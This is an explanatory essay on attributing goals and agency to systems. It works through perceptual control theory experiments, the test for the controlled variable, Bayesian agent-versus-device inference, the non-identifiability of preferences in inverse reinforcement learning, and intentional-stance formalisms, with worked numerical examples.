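Virgo and colleagues list three choices an observer has to make: which part to treat as the agent and where its boundary lies, what the agent is trying to do, and how it is doing it. In the example, these are the choices of heater or room, of G, and of R. They consider none of these an inherent property of the system, but add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

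The last two choices are easy to confuse. Suppose the room can also be at 18 or 22 degrees, and the heater switches on at 19 or below and off at 21 or above. An observer may count anything from 18 to 22 as success. The original four pairs still form a regulating set, but the largest such set now has eight pairs, leaving out only "off" at 18 and "on" at 22. With the larger set, "on" means anything from 18 to 21 and "off" anything from 19 to 22. The two sets therefore give the heater different beliefs, although its behaviour and goal are the same under both.

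Virgo and colleagues suggest three ways to do without the observer. One is to study every possible division, every goal and every way of achieving it. This is feasible for the heater, which has ten pairs with the room between 18 and 22 degrees, and so 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to choose a good set from them. From any starting pair, the system either ends up in the cycle of four or leaves the ten pairs first. The heater can therefore achieve a goal only if the good set contains all four pairs in the cycle, which is true of 2⁶, or 64, of the 1,024 sets. Keeping the room at exactly 20 is not among them, so the dynamics exclude that goal regardless of the observer. But 64 goals remain, including the trivial one of being in any of the ten pairs, and someone still had to decide that the heater's switch and the room's temperature were the variables that mattered.

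Another suggestion is to score the interpretations and prefer the best, but the result would depend heavily on the score. A score that favours the narrowest goal will always choose a good set equal to the regulating set, which makes the system's goal to do whatever it already does. Another score could measure how much the agent's state reveals about its environment. Over the heater's cycle, knowing whether the heater is on provides half a bit of information about the room's temperature, while a doorstop's single state provides none. This score correctly separates the heater from the doorstop, but it can't help with the choice between heater and room. Information of this kind is symmetric, so the room's temperature also provides half a bit about the heater.

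The remaining suggestion, from biology, is that perhaps some goals are more fundamental than others, and the good set should contain the states in which the system still exists. This is attractive for a living thing, which has essential variables in Ashby's sense. The theorem allows for it, because a good set can be about the agent's own state. The theorem then implies that a good regulator of itself can be interpreted as having a model of its environment. But a heater exists just as securely in a freezing room, so this rule would not give it the goal of keeping the room warm. A doorstop would achieve its goal simply by not breaking. The rule also needs a way to decide when a changing thing is still the same thing, which was Biehl's difficulty with the colliding gliders.

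## A person holding a cursor still: finding what a loop controls

An observer who only watches a heater and a room can rule out some goals, but dozens remain. Interfering with the system helps narrow them down. William Powers's *Living Control Systems*, a 1989 collection of his papers, describes experiments in which a computer disturbs what a person is doing and records the person's response. Powers used these experiments to support a theory now called perceptual control theory, which he began publishing with two colleagues in 1960.

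The theory holds that people and animals control what they perceive, not what they do. They vary their actions as much as necessary to keep a perception at a reference value set inside the organism. Someone taking a shower, for example, keeps adjusting the tap so that the warmth of the water on his skin stays the same. Powers thought that such an internal reference value was what we mean by a purpose.

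### The tracking task

A practised subject sits at a screen and holds a handle that pivots near the elbow. A short bar of light, the cursor, moves up and down over a fixed grid of dots, and the subject tries to keep it level with the middle row. Sixty times a second, the computer sets the cursor's height by adding a number for the angle of the handle to another number that drifts up and down at random:

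cursor = hand + disturbance.

The subject can't see or feel the disturbance except through the cursor. A run lasts a minute. Powers used regular waves at first, but a critic suggested that subjects were memorising them, so he switched to a random-number routine that would take 37,000 hours to repeat.

In a typical run, the cursor strayed from the line by about 2 per cent of full scale, and the handle traced a mirror image of the disturbance. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such relationship. The correlation between the handle and the disturbance was usually above 0.99 in size, while the cursor's correlation with either of them was usually below 0.1. Powers gave these as typical figures for practised subjects, without saying how many people he had tested, and urged others to repeat the work.

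Anyone with a mouse can do this, because the psychologist Richard Marken put a version online. Marken (2014), in *Nature of Control*, reports that the correlation between cursor and mouse is usually between −0.2 and 0.2, while the correlation between mouse and disturbance is stronger than −0.99. The person therefore seems to be responding to the disturbance, which they can't see, rather than to the cursor, which is the only thing they can see.

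### Why the cursor and the hand look unrelated

If the cursor barely moves, the hand must be cancelling nearly all of the disturbance, which explains the strong correlation between hand and disturbance. The cursor's small movements are the part of the disturbance that the hand fails to cancel. Their correlation with the hand's movements depends on how the person moves the hand in response to the cursor. The data suggested to Powers that the hand keeps moving as long as the cursor is off the line, and moves faster the further off it is. The thermostat whose heater output keeps climbing while any error remains follows the same rule.

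The table shows what such a controller does when the disturbance rises and falls slowly between 10 and −10.

| Moment | Disturbance | Hand | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance rising fastest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disturbance at its highest | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Disturbance falling fastest | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Disturbance at its lowest | −10 | 10 | 0 |

The hand is far out when the cursor is on the line, and near the centre but moving fastest when the cursor is furthest off. Over a full cycle, the cursor's position and the hand's position are uncorrelated, even though the cursor's position completely determines the hand's speed.

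Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, proves this for any smoothly varying quantity that stays within bounds. If h is such a quantity, the average of h times its own rate of change over a time t is

(h²_end − h²_start)/2t,

which shrinks towards zero as t grows. In his simulation of a loop like this one, with 1,000 seconds of random disturbance, the controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it controlled and −0.999 with the disturbance. A time delay between the action and its effect made little difference as long as the loop stayed stable.

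Many methods for inferring causes from statistics assume "faithfulness", roughly the idea that there is no causation without correlation. Kennaway argues that control loops routinely violate this assumption. The disturbance moves the cursor and the cursor moves the hand, but neither of those links shows up as a correlation. The disturbance and the hand are strongly correlated, although the disturbance affects the hand only through the cursor.

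The equation for the cursor alone doesn't produce this pattern. If the hand's position were always exactly −30 times the cursor's, their correlation would be −1, however good the tracking. The correlation disappears only if the controller accumulates the error, as in the table, or adds noise of its own.

Marken (2014), in *Stimulus-Response vs. Control*, tests whether any feature of the cursor's movement, such as its speed, causes the hand's movement. He tests all such features at once by using the same disturbance twice in one trial. The hand's movements in the two halves typically correlate at about 0.99, while the cursor's correlate close to 0, and rarely above 0.3. Marken reasons that if something about the cursor caused the hand to move as it did, the same hand movements should have come with the same cursor movements. To check whether people are repeating the movements from memory,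 he suggests closing your eyes when the repeat begins. The hand then no longer reproduces its earlier path, and the cursor wanders off.

A slight tremor would explain his result. Suppose that the disturbance has a standard deviation of 10, and that the hand cancels it except for a tremor with a standard deviation of 1, which is uncorrelated between the two halves. The cursor then moves only with the tremor, so its movements in the two halves have a correlation of 0, while the hand's have a correlation of 100/101, or about 0.99. The cursor can therefore guide the hand throughout, even though its own movements in the two halves are uncorrelated. Marken accepts that the cursor causes the hand's movements, and says that the hand's effect on the cursor masks this. His experiment shows how well a loop can mask a cause, but it doesn't show that there is no cause.

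### Whose properties the response reveals

Powers drew a further conclusion, which he found so troubling that he hesitated to believe it. Let g be the rule by which the handle moves the cursor. If the cursor stays at its reference value, then

g(hand) + disturbance = reference value, so hand = g⁻¹(reference value − disturbance).

The reference value is the only term on the right that describes the person. A psychologist who treats the disturbance as the stimulus and the hand movement as the response will find a smooth and reliable curve, but this curve is only the inverse of the rule g. Powers used the term "behavioural illusion" for the mistake of reading it as a law of human behaviour.

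He checked it by reprogramming the computer so that the handle had three times as much effect at the edge of the screen as at the centre. The curve relating hand movement to disturbance bent as the formula predicts. The cursor stayed as steady as before, and most subjects didn't notice the change. His everyday example is a bird whose eyes can't move in its head, watching a bug. The head turns exactly as far as the bug does, because any bird must turn that far to keep the bug in the middle of its view. The precision comes from this geometry, though it looks like fine calibration in the nervous system.

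Powers applied the same reasoning to a rat that gets a food pellet for every n presses of a lever. If the rat keeps its rate of food intake constant, it must press twice as fast when n doubles, and it should stop pressing when free pellets arrive at that rate. He held that both predictions match observation. If so, the increase in pressing shows little about the rat except that it controls its food intake.

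The illusion weakens as control gets worse. Powers estimated that the total gain around the loop in the tracking task was at least 30. At a gain of 30, the hand cancels 30/31 of the disturbance, or 96.8 per cent. A person twice as sensitive would cancel 60/61, or 98.4 per cent. That difference is due to the person, but it is easy to miss in a plot of the whole response. It is larger for faster disturbances, which the hand can't keep up with.

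### Estimating a plant from inside the loop

Engineers face the opposite problem when they try to measure a plant while its controller is running. Let y be the controlled variable, u the controller's action and d the disturbance. P is the effect of a unit of action on y, and C is the strength of the controller's response:

y = P·u + d and u = −C·y.

Solving the two equations together gives

y = d/(1 + PC) and u = −C·d/(1 + PC).

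Suppose an analyst has records of y and u, and d is the only outside influence. Dividing one expression by the other removes d and P, leaving y/u = −1/C. With P = 2 and C = 5, a disturbance of 11 gives y = 1 and u = −5, and a disturbance of 22 gives y = 2 and u = −10. Every point lies on a line with slope −0.2. The analyst will conclude that a unit of action lowers y by 0.2, when it actually raises y by 2. Collecting more data won't help, because the slope depends only on the controller. For systems whose response takes time, the same result holds at each frequency.

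If the analyst could also record d, a plot of u against d would have a slope of −5/11, or about −0.45. That is close to −1/P, which is −0.5, so a psychologist who plots actions against disturbances to learn about the person would mostly learn about the plant.

The standard remedy is to add a known, independent signal w to the action from outside the loop, so that u = −C·y + w. This moves y by P·w/(1 + PC) and u by w/(1 + PC), so dividing the change in y by the change in u gives P. In the example, a signal of 11 moves y by 2 and u by 1. With real data, the analyst divides the covariance of w and y by the covariance of w and u, and the disturbance averages out as long as it is unrelated to w. Varying the reference value also works, since it too changes the action from outside the loop.

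The analyst has to know what w was. If the controller has unrecorded random variation of its own, such as a hand tremor, then fitting a line to y and u gives a weighted average of P and −1/C, with weights equal to the variance of w and C² times the variance of d, respectively. P and −1/C have opposite signs, so some weights make the slope zero, and a controller with no memory can look as unrelated to its cursor as the one in the table.

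### The test for the controlled variable

Powers turned the loop's resistance to disturbance into a method for finding out what it controls. As a procedure, the test looks like this:

1. Guess a variable that the person may be controlling.
2. Calculate how much it would move under the disturbances acting on it if nobody were controlling it.
3. Disturb it, slowly and gently enough for the person to cope, and compare its actual movement with the calculated one.
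4. If it moves much less than it should, look for an action that opposes the disturbance. Then block the person's view of the variable, or the action itself, and see whether the variable starts to drift.
5. Repeat with other variables and with more exact definitions of the one that passed.

He demonstrated it on a screen with four cursors, each with its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all of them, pushing cursors 1 and 3 one way and cursors 2 and 4 the other. The subject picked one and held it steady. To identify it, Powers calculated

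S = 1 − √(V_expected/V_observed)

for every cursor. V_observed is the variance of the cursor's movement. V_expected is the variance of the handle's effect plus that of the disturbance, which is what the cursor would show if the two were unrelated. If each has a standard deviation of 10 and the cursor has one of 2, S is 1 − √(200/4), or about −6. Controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9, and the others came close to 0 in ten-minute runs. When he covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it. Covering the others made no difference.

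The cardboard is important because a picture nailed to a wall also moves far less than one would expect without knowing about the nail. Kennaway excludes nails by requiring a control system to draw on a source of energy, but step 4 excludes them without that requirement, since a nail holds just as well when nobody can see the picture.

In *Detection of Intention*, Marken presents a demonstration in which several cars trail a red one around the screen. One of them is following it, and the others only happen to take the same path. When the observer nudges the red car off course with a mouse, only the car following it changes course too.

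Interfering with a loop can also mislead an experimenter. As Kennaway points out, an experimenter who tries to fix a controlled variable at some value must either overpower the controller, which then no longer behaves normally, or fail and add another disturbance. For example, a candle next to a thermostat warms it, so the furnace burns less and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who noticed that the furnace burned less whenever the candle was lit might wrongly conclude that the system detects candles.

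### Wrong guesses and missing ones

Several variables can pass the test together. In the one-cursor task, the cursor's height on the screen and its distance from the middle row of dots both stay constant. Moving the grid of dots would distinguish them, because the person could no longer keep both constant. But no single disturbance distinguishes every pair of variables, and the person may be perceiving something only loosely related to what the experimenter measures.

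Another limit of the test is that the experimenter has to think of the right variable first. Powers asked subjects with the four cursors to hold constant some aspect of the display other than a single cursor's position. Many were baffled at first, but they could keep two cursors level with each other, or three in a straight line. He counted sixteen quantities that a subject could hold steady with the one handle, though only one at a time. Suppose somebody keeps cursors 1 and 4 level, and the disturbances are equally large and unrelated. Both cursors still wander up and down, and each has an S of about −0.7, while cursors 2 and 3 have an S of 0. An experimenter who tests the cursors one by one will find only a faint hint of control, and will see it clearly only by testing the gap between cursors 1 and 4.

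People are bad at guessing what someone is controlling when they can only watch. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed volunteers a 32-second video of two people at a whiteboard, each with a pen in one end of a knotted rubber band. The person on the right moved freely. The person on the left had been told to keep the knot over a dot, and viewers had to work out that instruction. None of the 102 viewers in the first study got it right. Online, 26 of 203 people who were new to the demonstration did. Telling people to watch the knot barely helped. Of those 40 people, 5 answered correctly, compared with 4 of 39 who watched the pen. Many viewers thought the person was drawing something.

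Some viewers answered that the person on the left was doing the opposite of the person on the right. Willett and colleagues count this as a mistake, because the instructions mentioned only the knot. But if both halves of the band stretch equally, the knot stays over the dot only when the pens make equal and opposite movements. Either goal would produce the same video, so I think this answer deserves more credit than the kangaroo answer. Making one half of the band stiffer would distinguish the two goals. Someone copying the other pen in reverse would let the knot drift off the dot, while someone trying to keep it there would adjust how far they moved.

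The test shows the value at which a variable settles, but not why. When Powers asked people to hold the cursor in "some other position", they did so just as accurately, so the screen and the handle don't determine the reference value. He also noted that if the subject aims at the wrong place, the experimenter can only stop and persuade the subject to aim somewhere else. The goal is then partly the experimenter's. In perceptual control theory, the explanation is that higher loops set the reference values of lower ones, so a person might hold the cursor still as a way of being helpful. That may well be true, but "being helpful" is another guess, and it is much harder to test with gentle disturbances than the position of a cursor.

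### Critics of the theory

In 1960, Chapanis, then president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists, dismissed control models of people as greatly oversimplified accounts of a few restricted kinds of behaviour, and said that he read "analogy" whenever anyone wrote "model". Powers answered that the machines in the analogy had been modelled on people. The engineers who built automatic controllers in the 1930s had to study how human operators did the job before they could replace them. This answers the complaint about analogy well, but it doesn't show that the model applies beyond the jobs those operators did.

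The claim that all behaviour controls perception also rules out very little, because enough control loops, suitably connected, could produce almost any behaviour. Powers warned against assuming that every example of behaviour involves control, yet he ended the same paper by offering control of input as the one principle to replace a thousand separate findings. Specific claims, such as that a person is controlling one cursor and not another, are easier to defend because the test can refute them.

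Kennaway's account and the good regulator theorem differ on whether a controller needs to know about its surroundings. Conant and Ashby thought it was better to sense a disturbance before it does harm than to regulate by error. Kennaway replies that a controller relying only on the disturbances it senses would leave all the others unopposed. He allows that sensing some disturbances can improve control, provided the controller also senses the variable it controls. On that reading, the cow that feels the cold through its skin still needs the temperature sensor in its brain.

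A close match between a model's mouse movements and a person's is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems because, by Powers's own argument, anything that keeps the cursor still has to make nearly the same movements. His simulations behaved the same way whether he made the simulated person linear or nonlinear. Supporters of the theory often cite such matches. Marken's simulated movements, for example, typically correlate with a person's at about 0.99.

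In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) had twenty adults use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. Each person did three blocks of 15 one-minute runs, with the last block at least a week after the others. The researchers fitted a model with four adjustable numbers to each person's first block: a reference value, a delay, a gain and a damping constant. These numbers differed between people but stayed fairly stable within each person. A person's own model also predicted their later movements better than models fitted to other people. So the tracking record does contain information about the individual, in the small errors that the behavioural illusion doesn't account for.

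The fitted reference value also improved the predictions. In studies like this one, it often comes out slightly above or below zero, although participants are told to line the cursor up exactly. Parker and colleagues interpret this value as the person's own goal. But the model acts on the difference between the reference value and the perceived gap, so a constant error in perceiving the gap has the same effect as a shifted goal. Similarly, a cold draught on a thermostat's sensor has the same effect as turning up the dial. The joystick movements would therefore be the same whether a person aims a little high or sees the cursor a little low.

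## An object moving on a grid: reading a goal from behaviour alone

Powers could push a cursor and see whether the person pushed back, but often an observer has only a recording. Suppose a film taken from above shows an object on a floor of square cells. Every second it moves one cell to the right, until it meets a wall and stays there. The object could be a robot driving across a flat floor to reach the wall, but it could equally be a ball rolling down a floor that slopes to the right.

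Let x be the object's cell, a the number of cells it moves by itself in a second (negative for left), and s the number of cells the floor carries it. Away from the wall,

x′ = x + a + s.

The film shows only that a + s = 1. The robot on the flat floor has a = 1 and s = 0, and the ball has a = 0 and s = 1. A robot with a = −1 on a steeper floor with s = 2 would leave the same track while driving left the whole time. A track therefore depends on both the object and its surroundings, so inferring a goal from it requires an assumption about the floor.

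### Device or agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's choice between stances into a calculation. They assume that somebody has already identified the system, its inputs and its outputs, so the floor's contribution is already settled. The observer can then describe the system either as a device, with a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, whose outputs follow from a function it optimises and a model of its surroundings.

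Three of Dennett's examples compare descriptions that mention a goal with descriptions that don't. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. One of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo picks strong moves without looking ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

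The observer doesn't know which device or which agent the system might be, and so averages over many of each. In the most general version, a description that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves it. Let M_d be the probability that the weighted devices give to the recorded outputs, and M_g the probability that the weighted agents give to them. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

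P(agent | track) = M_g/(M_d + M_g).

Suppose the object can move up, down, left or right, is already moving right, and takes nine more steps to the right across an empty floor. The devices in the trials react only to the cell ahead and the last move, which are the same at every step here. The formula for devices starts with equal chances for the four moves and raises the chance of a move each time it occurs. The first step therefore has a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on up to 9/12 for the ninth. The probability of all nine steps is the product of these, 1/220.

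Suppose an agent's goal is one of the four walls, each with a prior of 1/4. If the goal is the right-hand wall, the best move is always to the right, and the formula is needed only to estimate how reliably the object makes that move. The probabilities of the successive moves are 1/2, 2/3 and so on up to 9/10, and their product is 1/10. Multiplying by the prior gives 1/40. The other three walls add almost nothing, so the probability that the object is an agent is (1/40)/(1/40 + 1/220), or about 85 per cent.

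The result depends on how many goals the observer considers. With 22 equally likely goals, of which only one calls for moving right, the two descriptions are equally probable. With 40 such goals, the probability that the object is an agent falls to 35 per cent. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call their definition of agency relative.

### The grid-world trials

They tried the method on a triangle that an experimenter could steer among walls and four coloured balloons. A device's rule could depend on which of six kinds of cell was ahead and which of four moves came last, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. In the table, each score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a description gives to the track, so lower is better. A difference of 7 corresponds to odds of about 1,100 to 1.

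| Track | Device | Agent | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, not 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

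The long route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because that balloon is hard to reach. For the track with two destinations, Orseau and colleagues let the goal change at step t with a probability of 1/(t + 1). With a fixed goal, the agent's score was 92.1, worse than the device's.

Two of the verdicts for the device are weaker than they look. An onlooker might say that the triangle turning at walls wants to avoid them, but that goal wasn't among the four, so the trial never compared it with the rule "turn at a wall". For the random moves, the method gives a 92 per cent probability of a device, but giving each move a one in four chance would score 138.6, better than either description. The method assumes that one of the two descriptions is right, so it favours the device here only because the other description fits even worse.

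The general version, which admits every computable device, also has a difficulty. A device's program may contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most the length of the planner. If the planner takes 20 bits, the device description is at most about a million times less probable than the agent description, however long the track. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they take to plan, so everything might then look like an agent. As a possible remedy, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goal. They give no particular reason for doubling it rather than tripling it, and close cases will depend on the choice.

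### Accidents that look like aims

Kenton and colleagues object that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, so the method might call it an agent. This example is perhaps too easy to dismiss, since "it stays where it is" is about as short as a device description can get. A wind-up toy whose gears happen to take it along the shortest path through a maze would be harder to dismiss, because its turns make a long, irregular list, while "it wants the exit" is short. You can't detect the accident from a recording of one run, but you could by changing the maze. Kenton and colleagues base their own test on such changes.

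They also point out that a very small set of behaviours leaves nothing to compress. If an object chooses only once between left and right, each choice has a probability of 1/2 whether the object is a device with no known bias or an agent equally likely to want either side. The observer therefore still has the even odds between device and agent that they started with.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

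Suppose now that the observer is sure the object is an agent and only wants to know its goal. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are usually many. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, they always include a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy then does equally well.

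Zero reward is consistent with the nine steps to the right but gives no reason to expect them. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent picks at random among equally good moves, so a perfectly rational agent with no reward would go right nine times in a row with a probability of (1/4)⁹, or 1 in 262,144. Requiring a goal to predict the behaviour, rather than merely permit it, therefore rules out zero reward.

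The recording also fits many other rewards. Some differ only by a constant added to every reward or a positive number multiplying them all, which doesn't change the goal because the order of preference stays the same. But a reward for reaching the wall and a reward for each step to the right are different goals, and the recording fits both. An observer could tell them apart by watching the object in a room where the way to the wall begins with a step to the left.

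Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that such variety can be enough under an assumption about the agent's mistakes. Their agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, so it takes better moves more often but still takes worse ones. From how often it takes each move, an observer can work out how much better one move is than another in the long run, but not how much of the difference comes from the move itself and how much from what it leads to. The observer can separate the two by watching the agent with two different discount factors (the γ that makes later rewards count for less) or in sufficiently different environments. This works because the observer knows in advance how the agent's choices depart from the best ones.

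### Goals and errors

People's mistakes don't follow one known formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without such knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The policy is

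π = p(R).

They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and the whole environment, so watching for longer can't help. The table shows five pairs that produce the track of the object moving right.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best route | 1 for reaching the right-hand wall |
| Does the opposite of what its reward calls for | −1 for reaching the right-hand wall |
| Moves right whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |
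| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step to the right |
| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step to the right |

Any reward function fits any policy, because some planner ignores its reward and always produces that policy. This is a serious problem for a machine meant to help the person, because whatever plan it adopts, there is a reward function under which that plan falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

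Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair, the natural response, makes the problem worse. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a pair's planner to its reward yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs in the table are little more than the policy with a line or two of code added, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so a sensible pair and its opposite are almost equally simple.

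The sensible pair for a human is probably much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A planner that counts this as a bias has to specify how strong it is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when questioned, so the pair must contain choices that the policy doesn't settle. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. Their result also needs a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible pair is the single character 0. These limits are fair, but simplicity still can't single out the sensible pair, because the minus signs add very little length in any ordinary language.

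Orseau's formula has the same problem, because it treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In a corridor where the only moves are left and right, nine steps to the right have a probability of 1/10 whether the object's goal is the right-hand wall and it usually makes the best move, or its goal is the left-hand wall and it usually makes the wrong one. With four moves the tie disappears, since an object that avoids the best move has three others to choose from and would rarely pick the same one nine times. A prior that favours low error rates would break the tie in the corridor, but nothing in the object's track justifies that prior.

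Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They think that people must share some, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post, compares the problem to choosing between two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data will change their relative probability, and either will do for prediction. But which of two such accounts is true matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the object in the corridor.

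### Consistent readings

An observer who can see inside the system has more evidence. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the observer knows how the system's internal states change, and ask whether those states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state that its rewards depend on, only signals that are more likely in some states than in others.

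In their definition, the observer assigns to each internal state m a set of probabilities ψ(m) for the hidden states. This reading must pass two checks. First, after each input, the probabilities assigned to the machine's new state must be the ones that Bayes' rule gives. Second, the machine's output in state m must be the best action for someone with beliefs ψ(m). The belief maps for the heater had to pass a looser version of the first check, which used lists of possibilities instead of probabilities.

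Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number from 0 to 1, which they read as the probability that the hidden state is 1 and not 2. In state 0, the machine gives output 1. In the decision problem, that action makes hidden states 1 and 2 equally likely at the next step, and input 1 then arrives with a probability of 0.2 in hidden state 1 and 0.6 in hidden state 2. After input 1, Bayes' rule therefore gives hidden state 1 a probability of

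(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

The machine's own rule, which doesn't refer to beliefs or rewards, also takes it from 0 to 0.25. Its output changes at about 0.119, where the best action changes.

The beliefs have to be consistent but needn't be correct, because the hidden states and rewards belong to the interpretation and the definition never refers to the machine's actual surroundings. A machine can fit a decision problem even if the problem's states and rewards don't exist where the machine is. The definition also requires exact use of Bayes' rule, which excludes anything that reasons only approximately. However, it is easy to satisfy trivially. A problem with one hidden state and no rewards fits every such machine, because there is nothing to learn and every action is equally good.

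McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, don't examine the system's internal workings, but they assume that the observer knows how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. They attribute to it the aim of making a goal event happen at least once. Their "teleo-environment" consists of imagined surroundings and a signal for success that the system can't see. A system may be read as having the beliefs and the goal in a teleo-environment if no other policy would be more likely to succeed there. An observer attributes the beliefs and the goal together, and changing the goal generally means changing the imagined surroundings too.

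The goal therefore affects what the system seems to believe. Suppose an object either succeeds at its first step and enters room X, or fails and enters room Y. It enters X nine times out of ten, but it can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring success in X, and action B would bring it in Y. The object should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded and its choice no longer matters. From then on it behaves as if it were certain of being in Y, although an outsider would think X more likely. McGregor and colleagues prove that one can always update the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule if one also assumes that success hasn't happened yet. This holds for unlimited reasoners and for some limited ones.

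### A goal for every machine

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves the main result for telling agents from other things, which is that every deterministic policy is the uniquely best one for some teleo-environment. The proof builds an imagined world around the policy. As long as the system follows the policy exactly, it has a 3/4 chance of success at every step. A single departure sends it to a "doom" environment where it can never succeed. The actual policy is certain to succeed eventually. A policy that departs from it at the first move fails with probability 1/4, and one that first departs at the third move fails with probability 1/64.

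So a ball, a clock or a robot can each be a perfect pursuer of some goal. A policy with any randomness can't be uniquely best if all policies are allowed, because it is a mixture of other policies and at least one of those does at least as well. It can be uniquely best when memory is limited. A driver who wants to take the second exit, but can't remember whether they have passed one, never succeeds by always turning or always continuing. If they turn with probability 1/2 at each exit, they succeed a quarter of the time, the best a driver without memory can do.

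For unlimited systems, then, determinism is the only behavioural sign of being the best at something. McGregor and colleagues conclude that this challenges Orseau and colleagues' approach, and they doubt that it can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. They see it as a strength that one system can be read in many ways, since Dennett's stance was always optional and an observer may take it in more than one way.

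The theorem shows that a reading always exists, but Orseau's method ranks readings by length. To describe the doom world, the observer has to write out the whole policy and then add the rewards and punishments. This is longer than the device description and predicts nothing more, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives the device description more weight. "It wants the magenta balloon", however, is shorter than the list of turns it replaces. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say which readings are better or more natural, a gap that Orseau's ranking partly fills. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real systems can compute.

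But the probability is best understood as a measure of how much an observer gains by describing a system through a goal, so the ranking doesn't restore a boundary between two kinds of thing. The probability for the object moving right fell from 85 per cent to 35 per cent when the observer considered more goals, although the object hadn't changed. Orseau and colleagues come close to this view when they write that every physical system can be described either way. They can offer a reason to prefer "it wants the wall" to an explanation that relies on a world of doom. But unless they assume that the object is fairly competent, they have no similar reason to prefer it to "it hates the wall and gets everything wrong".

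## A mouse looking for cheese: testing for goals by changing what actions do

A film of an object moving right can't show whether it would have gone left if its apparent goal had been on the left. An experimenter can find out by moving the goal. In 2022, Kenton and colleagues proposed a definition based on experiments of this kind: an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

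Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75, and otherwise slips to the opposite side. A piece of cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it goes right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is there:

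P(cheese | chooses right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Choosing left succeeds with a probability of 0.30, so a mouse that wants the cheese should choose right. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, the two choices swap their chances of success, and a mouse that knows of the change will choose left. It should also choose left if, instead, the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, because aiming left is then the best way to reach the right-hand square. If both changes happen together, it should still choose right. A mouse that simply headed for the likelier side would choose incorrectly in that last case. Of the three changes, this is the only one after which a wind-up toy that always turned right would make the correct choice.

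### Changing an outcome and changing a rule

D is the mouse's choice, X is the square where it ends up, and U is whether it gets the cheese. These variables take new values on every run. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, the rule that produces its values. The rule for X is the chance of slipping, the rule for U is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the rule for D is the mouse's policy.

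Suppose the mouse has done a hundred runs and learned to go right. The definition is about changes to a rule, such as putting the cheese on the left in nine runs out of ten from now on, because the mouse can then learn from its failures. Picking the mouse up once and putting it down in the left-hand square changes only one outcome and gives it no chance to adapt. To measure the mouse's new policy after a rule change, the experimenter has to wait until its learning has settled and then watch many more runs.

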